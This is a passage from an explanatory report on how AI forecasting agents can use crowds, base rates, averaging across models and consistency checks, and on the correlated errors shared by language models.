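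Correlation this high sharply reduces the value of a crowd, as it does when polling errors are shared across states. With a correlation of 0.65, ten equally accurate agents are worth about one and a half independent ones. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports a similar effect in forecasts of COVID-19 cases, where combining models improved on a simple baseline by 34% but would have improved on it by 97% if the errors had been independent and unbiased.

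Better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement was higher among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Spiro also tested whether language models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did not move detectably closer to the models' forecasts than would be expected from both becoming more accurate. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered only the first few months after the launch. In finance, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research that found more one-sided trading in hard-to-analyze companies after ChatGPT launched, which is consistent with investors relying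 on the same models.

Shared models can also make prices more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Those models shared accurate information, and a shared mistake would presumably have pushed prices the wrong way just as efficiently.

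Agreement with such a market is therefore little more than one opinion counted twice, and should not make an agent more confident. If the traders use the same model, a gap between the market's 30% and the agent's 60% must come from different evidence, different instructions or random variation. The agent can check for random variation by running its forecast ten more times. If the new average is 45%, the blend is 35%.

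### When there is neither a crowd nor a good model

The agent should still write down a base forecast, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its judgment helped. A base rate will usually do. When Tiwari and colleagues had no usable statistical model, they took x, the number of times the event had happened in n past cases, and calculated

(x + 1/2) / (n + 1)

Three occurrences in ten cases give 32%. None in ten gives 4.5% rather than zero, which is sensible because the event could still happen. The agent can then adjust for the details of the case, but it should move from the base rate "only as far as the evidence justifies," a rule from the instructions for another forecasting agent, described in *AlphaBet* (2026).

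Averaging helps here too, preferably across different models. Tiwari and colleagues tested four models, and the best weighted combination scored 0.087, compared with 0.095 for the best single model. Lee and colleagues found that averaging Claude Opus 4.5 with Kimi K2.5 closed 40% of Opus 4.5's gap with the market, although no pair of models beat the market overall. Douven found that fitted weights beat a simple average of 15 models, but fitting them requires resolved questions.

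An agent without a crowd can also check its forecasts against one another. For example, a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one. If the agent in the example gives the event a 60% chance of happening and, in a separate run, a 55% chance of not happening, the two add up to 115% instead of 100%. The simplest fix is to subtract 7.5 percentage points from each, which leaves 52.5% for the event.

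In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested more elaborate ways to correct forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite, and had an agent using GPT-5.1 forecast them all. They then trained a smaller model to read the agent's reasoning for the whole group and revise the forecasts together.

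| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs on the original question | −6.6% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| Trained model that sees only the forecasts | −2.7% |
| Untrained language model that revises the forecasts | +4.0% |

The trained model also reduced inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. The untrained model eliminated them but made the forecasts less accurate, so consistent forecasts are not necessarily good ones. Inconsistency is most useful as a sign that the agent should recheck its reasoning. For anyone who can't train a model, averaging ten runs provides about 70% of the benefit.

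AI forecasters have their weakest record on some of the questions where they are most needed. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if Democrats won an election. Prediction markets rarely cover such questions, partly because they have to refund every bet when the condition isn't met.

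Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and it has since solved one. A single miss is weak evidence, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a poor base forecast. In a field changing this fast, a recent trend may be a better base than a long-run frequency.
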